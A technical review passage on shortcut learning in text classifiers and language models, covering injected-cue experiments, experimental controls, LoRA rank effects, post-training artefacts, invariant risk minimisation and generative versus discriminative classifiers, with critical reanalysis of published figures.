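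The injection step also randomly selects which texts get a misleading mark, so repeating only the training leaves out this source of variation. It is better to repeat the whole procedure with new injection seeds, using the same seeds for the correlated and random-placement models so that their results can be compared in pairs.

To avoid randomness, Wan and colleagues ran each experiment five times and reported the best result, but reporting the best run favors lucky results. Some of their test sets for natural shortcuts were also tiny. In one comparison, accuracy rose from 50% to 100% on a test set of only two items.

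### Minimum controls

| Possible cause | Symptom | Minimum control |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual text | Accuracy also falls with aligned cues | Train a second model with the same cues placed at random |
| The cue's own meaning | A model trained on clean text responds differently to each cue | Test a clean-trained model with the cues, and swap the pairing |
| Changed labels | People label the edited text differently | Have people label a sample without seeing the originals |
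| Length or source | Length or source alone predicts the label | Process all texts the same way and compare lengths by label and cue |
| Near-duplicates | Accuracy is higher on test text similar to the training text | Keep related texts and all versions of a sentence in the same split |
| Tuning | Reliance depends on the validation data | Tune on matched and on random-cue data, and report both |
| An unrepresentative template | Results or rankings change with the wording | Use several templates and report each result |
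| Chance variation | Results change with the seed | Repeat both injection and training, and report the mean and spread |

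## What language models did when trained on injected cues

Zhou and colleagues (2024) made the widest comparison of language models trained on injected cues, testing BERT, three Llama models and three training methods designed to resist shortcuts. All of these are now old, and most later experiments also used models from 2024 or earlier.

### Seven kinds of cue

Zhou and colleagues planted five of their seven cues in Yelp reviews, rated one to five stars, and in GoEmotions, a collection of short online comments. They kept four of the GoEmotions labels: neutral, amusement, joy and excitement. The five cues were the word "honestly", a set of its synonyms, country and city names, formal or casual register, and the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway.

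The researchers added the other two cues to beer reviews, where the task was to predict the palate rating. For the topic cue, they added a passage about either the beer's aroma or its appearance, and chose aroma more often when the palate rating was high. For the opinion cue, they added an aroma review with the same rating as the palate review.

The table shows how many points of macro F1 each classifier lost between the matched and reversed test sets when the cue was at full strength (λ = 1). Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes with equal weight. "n.s." means that Zhou and colleagues did not mark the drop as statistically significant.

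| Dataset and cue | BERT | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | Llama3-8B | A2R | CR | AFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp: "honestly" | 31 | 4 | 56 (n.s.) | 10 | 10 | 21 | 31 |
| Yelp: synonyms | 20 | 6 | 14 (n.s.) | 1 | 5 | 15 | 22 |
| Yelp: country or city | 33 | 4 | 7 (n.s.) | 2 (n.s.) | 0 | 17 | 29 |
| Yelp: register | 22 | 3 | 10 | 25 | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| Yelp: author's style | 33 | 5 | 13 | 8 | 36 | 22 | 32 |
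| GoEmotions: "honestly" | 48 | 32 | 11 (n.s.) | 23 | 15 | 31 | 45 |
| GoEmotions: synonyms | 34 | 8 | 2 | 19 | 16 | 16 | 45 |
| GoEmotions: country or city | 43 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 35 | 34 |
| GoEmotions: register | 49 | 36 | 36 | 31 | 29 | 19 | 49 |
| GoEmotions: author's style | 45 | 31 | 34 | 37 | 32 | 23 | 43 |
| Beer: topic | 13 | 1 (n.s.) | 2 | 2 | 19 | 6 | 15 |
| Beer: opinion | 21 | 3 | 9 (n.s.) | 23 | 17 | 21 | 22 |

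BERT lost at least 13 points with every cue. The Llama models lost less than BERT in 33 of 36 comparisons, but some of their losses were large. With the word "honestly" as the cue on GoEmotions, Llama2-7B scored 76.1 on the matched set and 44.2 on the reversed set. It scored 75.7 on comments without the word, so the word hardly helped on the matched set, and almost the whole gap came from the harm it did on the reversed set.

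The largest drop in the table is also the least trustworthy. Llama2-13B's macro F1 fell from 72.3 to 16.1 on Yelp with "honestly", but the drop isn't marked as significant, and the cell for its variance contains a division error, which suggests a single run. The figures are also hard to reconcile. On Yelp reviews without the word, the model's accuracy was 17.6%, below the 20% expected from guessing. Half of the reviews in the matched set don't contain the word. Even if the model had labelled every review with the word correctly, and all its correct answers on reviews without it had been for one-star reviews (which never get the word), its matched accuracy could have been only about 68%, but the reported figure is 72.7%. When the researchers lowered λ to 0.8, the drop in macro F1 was 2.5 points.

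Macro F1 is an unreliable measure for the Llama models. The five Yelp ratings are equally common in the test set, so macro F1 should be close to accuracy, as it is for BERT (with "honestly", a macro F1 of 62.5 and an accuracy of 63.4%). But Llama2-7B had a macro F1 of 51.4 and an accuracy of 71.9%, probably because the Llama models write their ratings as text. If a model occasionally writes a number that isn't on the scale, the calculation may count it as an extra class with a score of zero, and a few such answers then lower the average a lot.

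Zhou and colleagues suggest that Llama3-8B's improvements over Llama2-7B may make it better at capturing subtle features and so more susceptible to subtle cues. One piece of evidence is the register cue on Yelp, where Llama3-8B lost 25 points of macro F1 but less than 9 points of accuracy. The opinion cue in the beer reviews is better evidence. Llama3-8B's accuracy fell by 28 points there and Llama2-7B's by only 2, although Llama3-8B's results varied widely between runs.

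Place names gave the opposite pattern. BERT lost 33 and 43 points, and because the places in the test set were new to the classifiers, it must have learned something about the difference between countries and cities. The Llama models lost between 1 and 7 points, although they surely knew enough geography to use the cue, so evidently a model that can recognise a cue does not necessarily use it.

The models relied much less on the cue as λ decreased. On GoEmotions with "honestly" as the cue, lowering λ from 1.0 to 0.8 and 0.6 reduced BERT's drop from 48 points to 20 and 5, and Llama2-7B's from 32 to 24 and 7. This may be partly because a lower λ also makes the word's absence less informative. When the cue was the author's style, its influence fell more slowly, with drops of 45, 31 and 16 points for BERT. Every text in that experiment had one style or the other, so a lower λ changed how often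 each style appeared with each label but never removed the cue.

### Three methods that were supposed to resist the cues

The last three columns of the table are for methods designed to be robust. A2R and CR both select part of the text and predict the label from that part alone. Here, A2R selects whole sentences. CR is the method Zhang and colleagues tested on beer reviews with added commas and full stops. AFR fine-tunes BERT until it overfits, then retrains only the last layer, giving more weight to the kinds of example that are rare in the training data.

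Macro F1 dropped less with A2R than with ordinary BERT in nine of the twelve experiments. The same was true of CR in eleven and AFR in eight, though several of AFR's advantages were tiny. Country and city names barely affected A2R, probably because the name was in its own sentence, and A2R could leave that sentence out. A writing style is in every sentence, and on Yelp A2R's macro F1 dropped more than BERT's with both style cues.

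But a smaller drop doesn't always mean a better classifier. With "honestly" as the cue on GoEmotions, CR lost 31 points and BERT lost 48, but CR started from a much lower score. On the reversed test set, CR scored 17.5 and BERT 35.3. Across all twelve reversed test sets, A2R outscored BERT on five, and CR and AFR each outscored it on six. Someone who expected misleading cues would have gained little on average by choosing any of the three over BERT.

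AFR gives more weight to examples that contradict the shortcut, which may have put it at a particular disadvantage. At full strength, "honestly" appeared in every five-star review and in none of the one-star reviews, so those two classes contained no such examples.

### One date in a film review

Mateos Salles and colleagues controlled their models' predictions with a much smaller edit, inserting one date at a random position. Their comparison model labelled 14,003 of the 25,000 IMDB test reviews negative and 10,997 positive. When the negative training reviews and every test review contained a date, the model labelled 24,686 test reviews negative. When the positive training reviews contained the dates instead of the negative ones, it labelled 24,488 positive. Half of the test reviews belong to each class, so accuracy must have been close to 50% in both cases.

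They fine-tuned these models with LoRA, whose added matrices *B* and *A* correct an original weight matrix *W*:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

*B* is tall and narrow, and *A* is short and wide. Their shared dimension is the rank *r* of the adapter. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, a rank of 1 means training 2,000 numbers, and a rank of 64 means training 128,000. A higher rank lets fine-tuning change the model in more ways.

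To see how rank affects reliance, the researchers put the cue in half of the training reviews of one class. Light injection added one cue token to each of these reviews, and heavy injection added cue tokens equal to 10% of the review's length. The table shows results for Snowflake-arctic-embed-l, which has 335 million parameters. Each figure is the model's accuracy on test reviews with the training cues minus its accuracy on clean reviews, in percentage points.

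| Injected cue | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One date | 4.2 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| One country | 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| One HTML tag | 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Dates, 10% of length | 11.5 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Countries, 10% of length | 8.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| HTML tags, 10% of length | 9.9 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.3 |

Mateos Salles and colleagues conclude that a higher rank makes models more vulnerable to light injection but more robust to heavy injection. The table shows one exception for light injection, where the effect of a single date fell slightly as rank rose.

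The second half depends on how they measured reliance. The difference they call "accuracy degradation" is the accuracy gained from a helpful cue, and a cue can't help with a review that the model already labels correctly. The dates were in half of the reviews of one class, or a quarter of the test set. A gain of 11.5 points therefore means that without the dates, the rank-1 model mislabelled at least 46% of those reviews. For the rank-64 model, the figure is at least 16%. The smaller gain at rank 64 is consistent with a model that classifies clean reviews better, but it doesn't show that misleading dates would cause fewer errors, and the model that assigned 24,686 reviews to one class because of a date had a rank of 64.

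Results for longer training also suggest that the rank-1 adapters had more left to learn. For the smallest model, with 22 million parameters, the gain from heavy injection at rank 1 fell from 20.1 points after 500 training steps to 7.0 after 5,000 and 5.3 after 30,000.

The same limit explains why the smallest model, with heavy injection, gained 10.04 points at both rank 16 and rank 32 on CommonsenseQA, a dataset of questions with five possible answers. Marking half of one answer class can raise the average accuracy over the classes by at most about 10 points. The model must therefore have answered nearly all the marked questions correctly and nearly none of the same questions without the marks.

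These effects also occur without LoRA. When the researchers trained all of a model's parameters under heavy injection, the gain was 14.8 points for OpenELM-3B and 6.2 for Llama-3.2-3B, compared with about 1 point for each with LoRA at rank 64. For three smaller models, the two methods gave fairly similar results. The warning to LoRA users in the paper's title therefore applies at least as much to people who use ordinary fine-tuning.

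### Artefacts in the answers

The experiments described so far put the cue in the text to be classified. A related problem can arise in training a chatbot, when the good answers in the training data share an irrelevant feature. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted such features in the training answers for three Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The tasks were math word problems, questions about a document, and writing under constraints such as a maximum sentence length.

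They compared three methods of post-training, the stage that turns a general language model into an assistant:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good answers.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one.
- Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also uses good and bad answers, but doesn't need them in pairs.

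For each method, either 10% or 90% of the training data had the artefact. The table shows the three models' average accuracy, in percent. It leaves out two writing tasks on which nearly all the models scored close to zero.

| Task and artefact in the good answers | SFT, 10% → 90% | DPO, 10% → 90% | KTO, 10% → 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: a particular word | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
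| Documents: a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Documents: answer is late in the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Documents: always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Mathematics: a particular word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Mathematics: answer is from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Writing: tiny vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

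The artefacts most like an injected cue (a word or a date) changed accuracy by less than 3 points. This is consistent with the earlier results, because a model can add an unnecessary date to its answer and still be right. The test also had no equivalent of a reversed cue. The worst result came from training data in which the good answer was nearly always "no answer", so the model learned to give a wrong response rather than follow a cue.

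Shuieh and colleagues found that the preference methods (DPO and KTO) did better in mathematics and SFT did better on documents. These differences were already present with the artefact at 10%, so they are mostly not about resistance to it. DPO's performance changed least between 10% and 90%, but DPO also had the lightest training. SFT used a learning rate about seven times as high and made three passes through the data instead of one, which gave the models more opportunity to learn everything in it, including the artefact. The study also had no model trained on artefact-free data, so it can't show how much damage the artefact had already done at 10%.

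### Easily extracted features

Hermann and colleagues had shown with artificial data that networks favour features that are easy to extract from the input. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested the same idea with GPT-2 in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They built on work from 2021 that had found this preference in supervised fine-tuning. They instead used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a text, receives a score for it, and becomes more likely to write texts that score well.

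GPT-2 had to continue film reviews. It got a high score for a positive continuation if the prompt contained a target feature, and for a negative one if it didn't. In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of ten, and the target feature was a rating above six. The injected cue was the word "review" in front of the rating.

The researchers measured how easy a feature is to extract by its minimum description length (MDL). They trained a small classifier to detect the feature, then calculated how many bits it would take to transmit the classifier together with the correct labels. A feature that the classifier learns quickly needs few bits. They then compared the two features using the ratio

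relative extractability of the target = MDL(cue) / MDL(target).

When the cue and the target always occurred together in training, a model could rely on either one and get the same score. GPT-2 did better on prompts containing only one of the two when the target was relatively easy to extract.

The researchers then added prompts with the cue but not the target, as evidence against the cue. Let *p* be their share of the training data, with the rest divided equally between prompts with both features and prompts with neither. The cue strength, meaning the probability that a prompt with the cue also has the target, is then

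(1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*).

GPT-2 needed more evidence to score well on prompts with only the cue when the target was harder to extract. For a target that distinguished "film" from "movie", 1% evidence was enough (a cue strength of 0.98). The rating task needed 5% (0.90), and a task based on counting spaces needed 50% (0.33). Even at 50%, GPT-2 had not learned to count spaces. Its score on prompts with both features fell sharply, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to always write negative continuations.

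In 2026, experimenters used a similar comparison to rank 37 text features with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight language model. They trained it to separate two groups of passages that differed in two features, for example Spanish texts with code and English texts without code. They then tested it on the other two combinations, here Spanish without code and English with code. In this example, the model sorted the passages by language and ignored whether they contained code.

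From many such contests, they calculated one strength value for each feature, so that the difference between two values predicts which feature the model will follow. (This strength is a property of the feature and the model, unlike cue strength, which is a property of the dataset.) For pairs left out of the calculation, the prediction was right 92% of the time with fine-tuning and 96% with probes. Features that affect the whole passage, such as its language or the use of digits in place of letters, were among the strongest, while whether the passage contained a lie was among the weakest.

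Probes and fine-tuned models often relied on different features. A feature's influence on a probe closely matched how far it moved the passage's average representation. A single planted string hardly moves that average, but it influenced fine-tuned models much more than probes. An injected-cue experiment that trains only a layer on top of averaged, frozen representations may therefore underestimate how strongly a model would rely on the same cue after ordinary fine-tuning.

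The experimenters also added counterexamples, in which the two features conflicted and the label followed the weaker one. The effect of these counterexamples depended on their number, not their share of the data. If this holds more generally, models trained on two datasets with the same cue strength but different sizes will rely on the cue to different degrees. The results are provisional because AI agents did most of the coding without a detailed review.

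### How a neutral word takes on a label

In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) examined how a model represents the cue internally. They filtered Amazon reviews so that every review containing "book" was positive and every review containing "movie" was negative. They also filtered online comments so that every comment containing "people" was toxic. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa on each dataset.

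Accuracy on the filtered Amazon test data was 95.7%. On unfiltered test reviews that contained at least one of the two words, it was 53.3%, about the same as guessing. RoBERTa trained on an unfiltered sample of the same size scored 95.6% on those reviews.

To see how fine-tuning had changed the model's representations of words, the researchers fed it each word on its own, recorded the resulting list of numbers, and compared the lists to find each word's nearest neighbours. Before fine-tuning, the neighbours of "movie" included "film", "music" and "picture". Afterwards they included "disappointing", "flawed" and "wasted". The neighbours of "book" changed from words such as "store" and "library" to "perfect" and "remarkable".

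Chew and colleagues scored this shift by comparing a word's 100 nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning. They used a model trained on unfiltered data to assign the neighbours a positive probability, and measured how much it changed. "Movie" scored 67.4 after training on the filtered reviews and 0.09 after training on unfiltered ones. "Film", which they had not tied to either label, scored 0.03 in both cases. The shift was weaker but still present when the words predicted the label 80% or 90% of the time.

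They conclude that the model treats "movie" as a negative word because its representation has moved close to those of truly negative words. This is plausible, but they measured this in the model's last layer, just before it predicts the label. Fine-tuning tends to group texts there by predicted class, so a word that makes the model predict "negative" would end up near other such words regardless of why it has that effect.

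A test with a frozen encoder is more informative because the representations can't change. Accuracy was 89.5% on the filtered data and 77.3% on the unfiltered reviews with the words. The gap shrank from 42 points to 12, so the drift probably accounts for much of the reliance. Drift can't explain the remaining 12 points, but the added classification layer can learn to use "book" and "movie" without any change in their representations. Because filtering removed all negative reviews mentioning "book", words such as "chapter" and "author" probably became positive cues too.

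### Cues in the examples of a prompt

A large language model can also learn a classification task from a few labelled examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning, and a cue planted in the examples can affect it too. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) found that models tended to use such cues in classification and in extracting information from text, and that larger models were more likely to do so.

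A few examples often don't show which feature should decide the label. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues wrote prompts in which two features predicted the labels equally well, and the GPT-3 models they tested clearly relied on some features more than others. As in fine-tuning, then, a cue's effect depends on which feature it competes with. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues tested six types of shortcut and found that prompted models also differ in how much they depend on shortcuts.

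### Does a larger model rely less on the cue?

The findings on model size conflict. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the Llama models usually lost less performance than the much smaller BERT. But the Llama models were also trained differently, with LoRA-style adapters and written instructions, so size may not be the reason. Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B had the same kind of training, and the larger model lost more with all five Yelp cues and both beer cues. On GoEmotions, it lost less with three cues and about as much or slightly more with the two style cues.

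Mateos Salles and colleagues also fine-tuned a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters on film reviews, with dates added to half of the positive ones. The dates raised its accuracy by 12.3 points. By the same arithmetic as before, the model must have mislabelled about half or more of those positive reviews when they had no date, which is a very high error rate for a model of that size on such an easy task. It had probably learned to treat a missing date as a sign of a negative review.

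In Shuieh and colleagues' experiments, the 70-billion-parameter model fell the most of the three after supervised fine-tuning on "no answer", from 47.2% to 7.0%. With DPO, the same model lost only 1.5 points. Together with Tang and colleagues' prompt results, this makes it hard to argue that size alone protects a model. A larger model is better at the task, which reduces the need for a cue, but it is also better at learning any regularities in the data.

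No published study appears to have planted a cue in the training data of a frontier model from 2026. The strongest models mostly run on their developers' servers, so outside researchers can fine-tune them only if the developer offers fine-tuning. Prompt experiments like those of Tang and colleagues would be much easier to repeat on these models, but the published ones also used older models.

Findings about how training data affects reliance on cues are more consistent than findings about how the choice of model affects it. Models relied more on a cue when it was more closely tied to the label, when it was easier to extract than the task signal, and when there were few counterexamples. The effect of adapter rank will remain unclear until someone repeats the experiment with misleading cues in the test text.

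## Comparing training methods meant to resist shortcuts

If an exclamation mark and the words of a review both predict the label, the training data alone don't show which is irrelevant. A training method meant to ignore the mark needs another way to tell them apart. IRM uses differences between portions of the training data, while generative classifiers model the whole text. Causal fine-tuning compares a text's representations before and after fine-tuning, and inoculation prompting gives the model a description of the cue.

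### How invariant risk minimisation works

Suppose that a mark matches the label in 70% of texts in one training environment and 90% in the other, while the words are equally informative in both. No single level of confidence in the mark is right for both environments, but one level of confidence in the words is. IRM looks for a representation of the text, Φ, for which the same classifier, *w*, is the best possible one in every environment:

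minimise Σₑ *R*ₑ(*w* ∘ Φ), where *w* is a classifier that minimises *R*ₑ(*w* ∘ Φ) in each environment *e*.

Here *R*ₑ is the average loss in environment *e*, which is high when the classifier gives the recorded labels a low probability.

This problem is too hard to solve directly for a neural network, so researchers usually use an approximation called IRMv1. The network gives each text *x* a score *f*(*x*), and *w* is just a number that multiplies the score and stays fixed at 1. Each training step then works as follows:

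1. Calculate the average loss separately for each environment.
2. Calculate how fast that loss would change if *w* moved slightly away from 1, which would make every prediction more or less confident. The rate is zero if the current confidence suits the environment.
3. Square the rate, multiply it by a penalty weight λ and add it to the loss.
4. Add up the totals for all environments, and adjust the network to reduce the sum.

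The full objective is

Σₑ [*R*ₑ(*f*) + λ (∂*R*ₑ(*w* · *f*)/∂*w* at *w* = 1)²].

The table shows this for two simple classifiers, with λ set to 100. The first uses only the mark and treats it as 80% reliable, which is its average reliability over both environments. The second uses only the words and matches 76.4% of the recorded labels in each environment, as in the earlier example with a fifth of the labels flipped.

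| Classifier | Loss, both environments | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark only | 1.00 | 3.84 | 4.84 |
| Words only | 1.09 | 0 | 1.09 |

Standard training has no penalty, so it favours the mark over the words, although combining them would reduce the loss further. With the penalty, IRM favours the words over the mark. If the mark had a strength of 0.8 in both environments, its penalty would be zero and IRM would not discourage its use.

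*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that this approximation, IRMv1, can miss the stable features it is meant to find and is sensitive to which examples are in the sample. A large network can also make the penalty useless by memorising the training labels. Its predictions are then confident and correct in every training environment, so both the loss and the penalty are close to zero, whatever features it uses.

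### IRM on nine versions of the data

Grunenwald and colleagues avoided the memorisation problem by freezing the DistilBERT encoder and training a single layer on top. They compared IRM with standard training on three datasets, using cues created by the label, by a hidden common cause or by selection. The table gives accuracy in percent, with standard training before the arrow and IRM after it.

| Source of the cue | Dataset | Matched text | Reversed text |
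|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Amazon books | 81.4 → 75.8 | 11.7 → 67.2 |
| Label | AG News | 81.0 → 76.9 | 41.7 → 79.8 |
| Label | Film genres | 81.2 → 79.0 | 14.7 → 72.8 |
| Hidden cause | Amazon books | 86.9 → 83.3 | 50.1 → 63.8 |
| Hidden cause | AG News | 86.2 → 74.5 | 24.4 → 69.9 |
| Hidden cause | Film genres | 74.0 → 71.8 | 62.2 → 69.1 |
| Selection | Amazon books | 84.3 → 78.8 | 54.4 → 72.1 |
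| Selection | AG News | 92.6 → 88.1 | 75.6 → 83.6 |
| Selection | Film genres | 79.4 → 71.6 | 20.9 → 70.1 |

Compared with standard training, IRM was 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points more accurate on reversed text and 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate on matched text. The gains vary so much mainly because standard training's accuracy on reversed text ranged from 11.7% to 75.6%, while IRM's stayed between 63.8% and 83.6%. A large gain therefore mostly indicates that the cue strongly affected standard training.

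With the label-generated cue on AG News, IRM did slightly better on reversed text than on matched text. This is odd because a method that ignores the cue should do about equally well on both. The validation labels may have been noisier than the test labels, or the classifier may have learned to predict slightly against the cue.

Grunenwald and colleagues chose λ by comparing accuracy on reversed text, which isn't possible when the shortcut is unknown. This way of choosing λ probably doesn't explain the gains for label-generated and selected cues, because all four values they tried beat standard training on those cues when 20% of the labels were flipped.

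For cues with a hidden common cause, however, standard training beat every version of IRM in the same search, on all three datasets and at every level of label noise. On AG News with 20% noise, for example, standard training scored 81.4% and the best version of IRM scored 78.3%. This contradicts both the paper's statement that IRM consistently won and its main result for this type of cue, where IRM scored 69.9% and standard training 24.4%. The search averaged over several cue strengths, which may explain some of the difference, but the advantage of IRM for this type of cue is uncertain.

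The AG News result in the main table depends on label noise. Without it, standard training beat IRM with the usual λ of 100 when the label-generated cue was reversed (80.7% against 73.3%). On the other two datasets, IRM was still ahead by 17 and 26 points.

### Gender and actor names

Grunenwald and colleagues then tested a correlation that already existed in Bias in Bios, a dataset of about 400,000 short biographies labeled with each person's profession and gender. The classifier had to distinguish a profession with mostly men from one with mostly women, such as physicians from nurses. Names and pronouns served as the cue.

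The researchers resampled the biographies so that the subject's gender matched the usual gender for their profession 99% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and never in the test data. They also flipped 25% of the training labels to weaken the task signal.

Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy on the reversed test was 43.4% with standard training and 78.8% with IRM. The gain was larger for the five pairs with the most similar biographies (28.3% to 72.3%) than for the five least similar (58.4% to 85.3%). Similar professions share more vocabulary, so gender is a relatively easy way to tell them apart. For attorneys and paralegals, IRM reached only 47.1%, slightly below chance.

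The actor-name experiment shows that a stronger penalty isn't always better. Actor names were in 5% of the film reviews, with a cue strength of 1.0 in one environment and 0.85 in the other. With standard training, the average accuracy loss from a misleading name (ACAC) was 18.6 points. A λ of 10 reduced this to 14.6 and slightly raised accuracy over all versions of the reviews, from 73.9% to 74.5%. A λ of 100 reduced the ACAC to 4.9, though partly because opposite effects on the two classes offset each other in the average. It also lowered accuracy on reviews without a planted name from 75.9% to 71.6%.

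The best λ depended on how common the names were. When 25% of reviews contained one, a λ of 50 reduced the ACAC from 29.1 to 11.5 points and raised overall accuracy by about a point. When 5% of reviews contained one, the same λ slightly lowered overall accuracy. Choosing λ well therefore requires some knowledge of the cue.

### Environments that expose the cue

Injected cues suit invariant risk minimisation (IRM) because the experimenter can vary the cue's strength between environments and keep everything else the same. Data that already come in groups, such as reviews from two websites, rarely differ only in the strength of a shortcut. The shortcut may be equally strong on both websites, in which case IRM doesn't penalise the model for using it. Or the same rating may mean different things on the two websites, in which case IRM also penalises the model for using the words that express the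 reviewer's opinion.

Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when It Works and When It Doesn't*, tested IRM on natural language inference. They began with artificial data and an artificial bias, then planted a bias in a natural dataset, and finally used natural data with natural biases. In the natural settings, they found it difficult to get the model to learn complex features instead of the bias.

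Grunenwald and colleagues report that IRM brought limited benefits when the environments were existing text genres, and did better when the environments were designed to differ in a known bias. This supports their view that IRM works when the environments expose the shortcut.

But constructed environments are not enough on their own. In their main experiments on natural biases, Dranker and colleagues also used two environments with bias strengths of 0.7 and 0.9, the same values as in most of the nine tests above. The classifier must be able to learn the task signal well enough to do without the shortcut. This is easier when classifying news topics, where many words indicate the answer, than when working out how two sentences relate.

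### Do generative classifiers avoid shortcuts?

An ordinary, or discriminative, classifier estimates the probability of each label given the text. A generative classifier instead estimates how probable the text would be under each label. With a GPT-type model, the researcher puts a label in front of the text, adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens, and repeats this for every label:

log *P*(*x* | *y*) = Σᵢ log *P*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁, *y*).

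The prediction is the label that makes the text most probable, with an adjustment if some labels are more common than others.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that shortcuts do less harm to generative classifiers than to discriminative ones. Once a discriminative classifier can label most training texts correctly from a cue, its loss on those texts is small, so they do little more to make it learn the task. A generative classifier has to predict every word, so it keeps learning about the task signal too. Li and colleagues measured how strongly individual training examples pushed each model to change. The push from examples that fit the shortcut soon almost disappeared for the discriminative model but stayed roughly constant for the generative one.

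Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, argue instead that generative classifiers are more vulnerable to shortcuts. A generative classifier models everything typical of a class, including the shortcut, so texts that conflict with the shortcut get a low probability under their correct label. A discriminative classifier can ignore features it doesn't need to tell the classes apart.

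Both arguments are about imperfect models. If two classifiers had learned the training distribution exactly, then by Bayes' rule they would make identical predictions and give the cue the same weight. Any difference must come from limited data, the choice of model or the training process, so there is no reason to expect the same one to do better every time.

#### SST-2 in two styles

Kasa and colleagues used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rewrite SST-2 sentences in Gen Z slang or Shakespearean style. Positive sentences were usually rewritten in slang and negative ones in Shakespearean style, with cue strengths from 0.5 to 0.9. In the test data, they assigned the styles at random. They compared BERT, used as a discriminative classifier, with GPT-2, used as a generative classifier.

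At a strength of 0.9, worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT and close to zero for GPT-2. Kasa and colleagues add that both had an overall accuracy of about 90%, but this can't be true on the test data they describe. Random styles make the four combinations of label and style about equally common. If GPT-2 got everything wrong in one of them, its overall accuracy could be at most 75%. BERT's could be at most

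(100 + 100 + 100 + 27)/4 ≈ 82%.

The 90% overall accuracy must come from a different test set or from groups of unequal size. One likely source is a test set with the same correlation as the training data, where each conflicting group would make up only about 5% of the examples. A classifier could then get every example in one of those groups wrong and still score 95%. The worst-group results may still be right, but they probably shouldn't be compared with the overall accuracy as if both came from the same test.

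GPT-2 also had lower worst-group accuracy than BERT at a strength of 0.5, where style was unrelated to the label, so that part of the difference can't come from learning the planted correlation. The gap widened as the cue became stronger, which is better evidence that the correlation affected the two models differently. But the models differ in architecture and pretraining as well as in how they classify, and the language experiments used a single random seed.

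#### Toxic comments

Both teams also used CivilComments, a dataset of online comments in which mentions of groups such as Muslims or women correlate with the "toxic" label. The table gives accuracy in percent for models trained from scratch. The results from Kasa and colleagues are for their 30-million-parameter models, which are the closest in size to Li and colleagues' 42-million-parameter generative classifier.

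| Study | Classifier | Overall | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Discriminative encoder | 90.6 | 53.3 |
| Li and colleagues | Discriminative, same network as the generative one | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| Li and colleagues | Label after the text | 91.7 | 35.4 |
| Li and colleagues | Generative | 79.8 | 61.4 |
| Kasa and colleagues | BERT (discriminative) | 91.7 | 43.3 |
| Kasa and colleagues | GPT-2, label after the text | 91.6 | 52.9 |
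| Kasa and colleagues | GPT-2, generative | 89.7 | 27.1 |

The generative classifier of Li and colleagues had the best worst-group accuracy but by far the lowest overall accuracy. About 88.6% of the comments are not toxic, so always answering "not toxic" would have given higher overall accuracy. The classifier must therefore have flagged many harmless comments as toxic. Flagging more comments raises accuracy on toxic ones, and if those are the hardest groups, worst-group accuracy can improve even if the classifier relies no less on the identity terms.

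How the researchers chose their final models may have contributed. Li and colleagues selected models by class-balanced accuracy, which counts the rare toxic class as much as the common one. Kasa and colleagues used a weighted F1 score, which depends mostly on the common class. In Li and colleagues' study, a discriminative classifier trained with more equal classes reached 58.1% on the worst group and 90.1% overall, so balancing the classes provided more than half of the generative classifier's advantage over the standard encoder.

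Li and colleagues also compared many training runs and found that generative classifiers tended to do better on the worst group than discriminative ones with the same overall accuracy. This is evidence that the balance between classes isn't the whole explanation. A more direct test would adjust every classifier to flag the same share of comments and then compare the groups.

Kasa and colleagues' smallest generative model had a worst-group accuracy of zero, an overall accuracy of 88.6% and a weighted F1 of 0.833. They count this result against generative classifiers, but a model that always answers "not toxic" would get exactly the same scores. Their model had probably not learned to detect toxicity at all, so the result is weak evidence about shortcuts.

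Putting the label after the text also gave conflicting results. With this order, the model learns to predict the words without knowing the label, then predicts the label at the end. Li and colleagues found that this made no difference, but Kasa and colleagues found that it beat BERT by almost ten points on the worst group. Only Li and colleagues kept the network the same in their comparison, so the change of network may explain the improvement that Kasa and colleagues found.

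#### Artificial data

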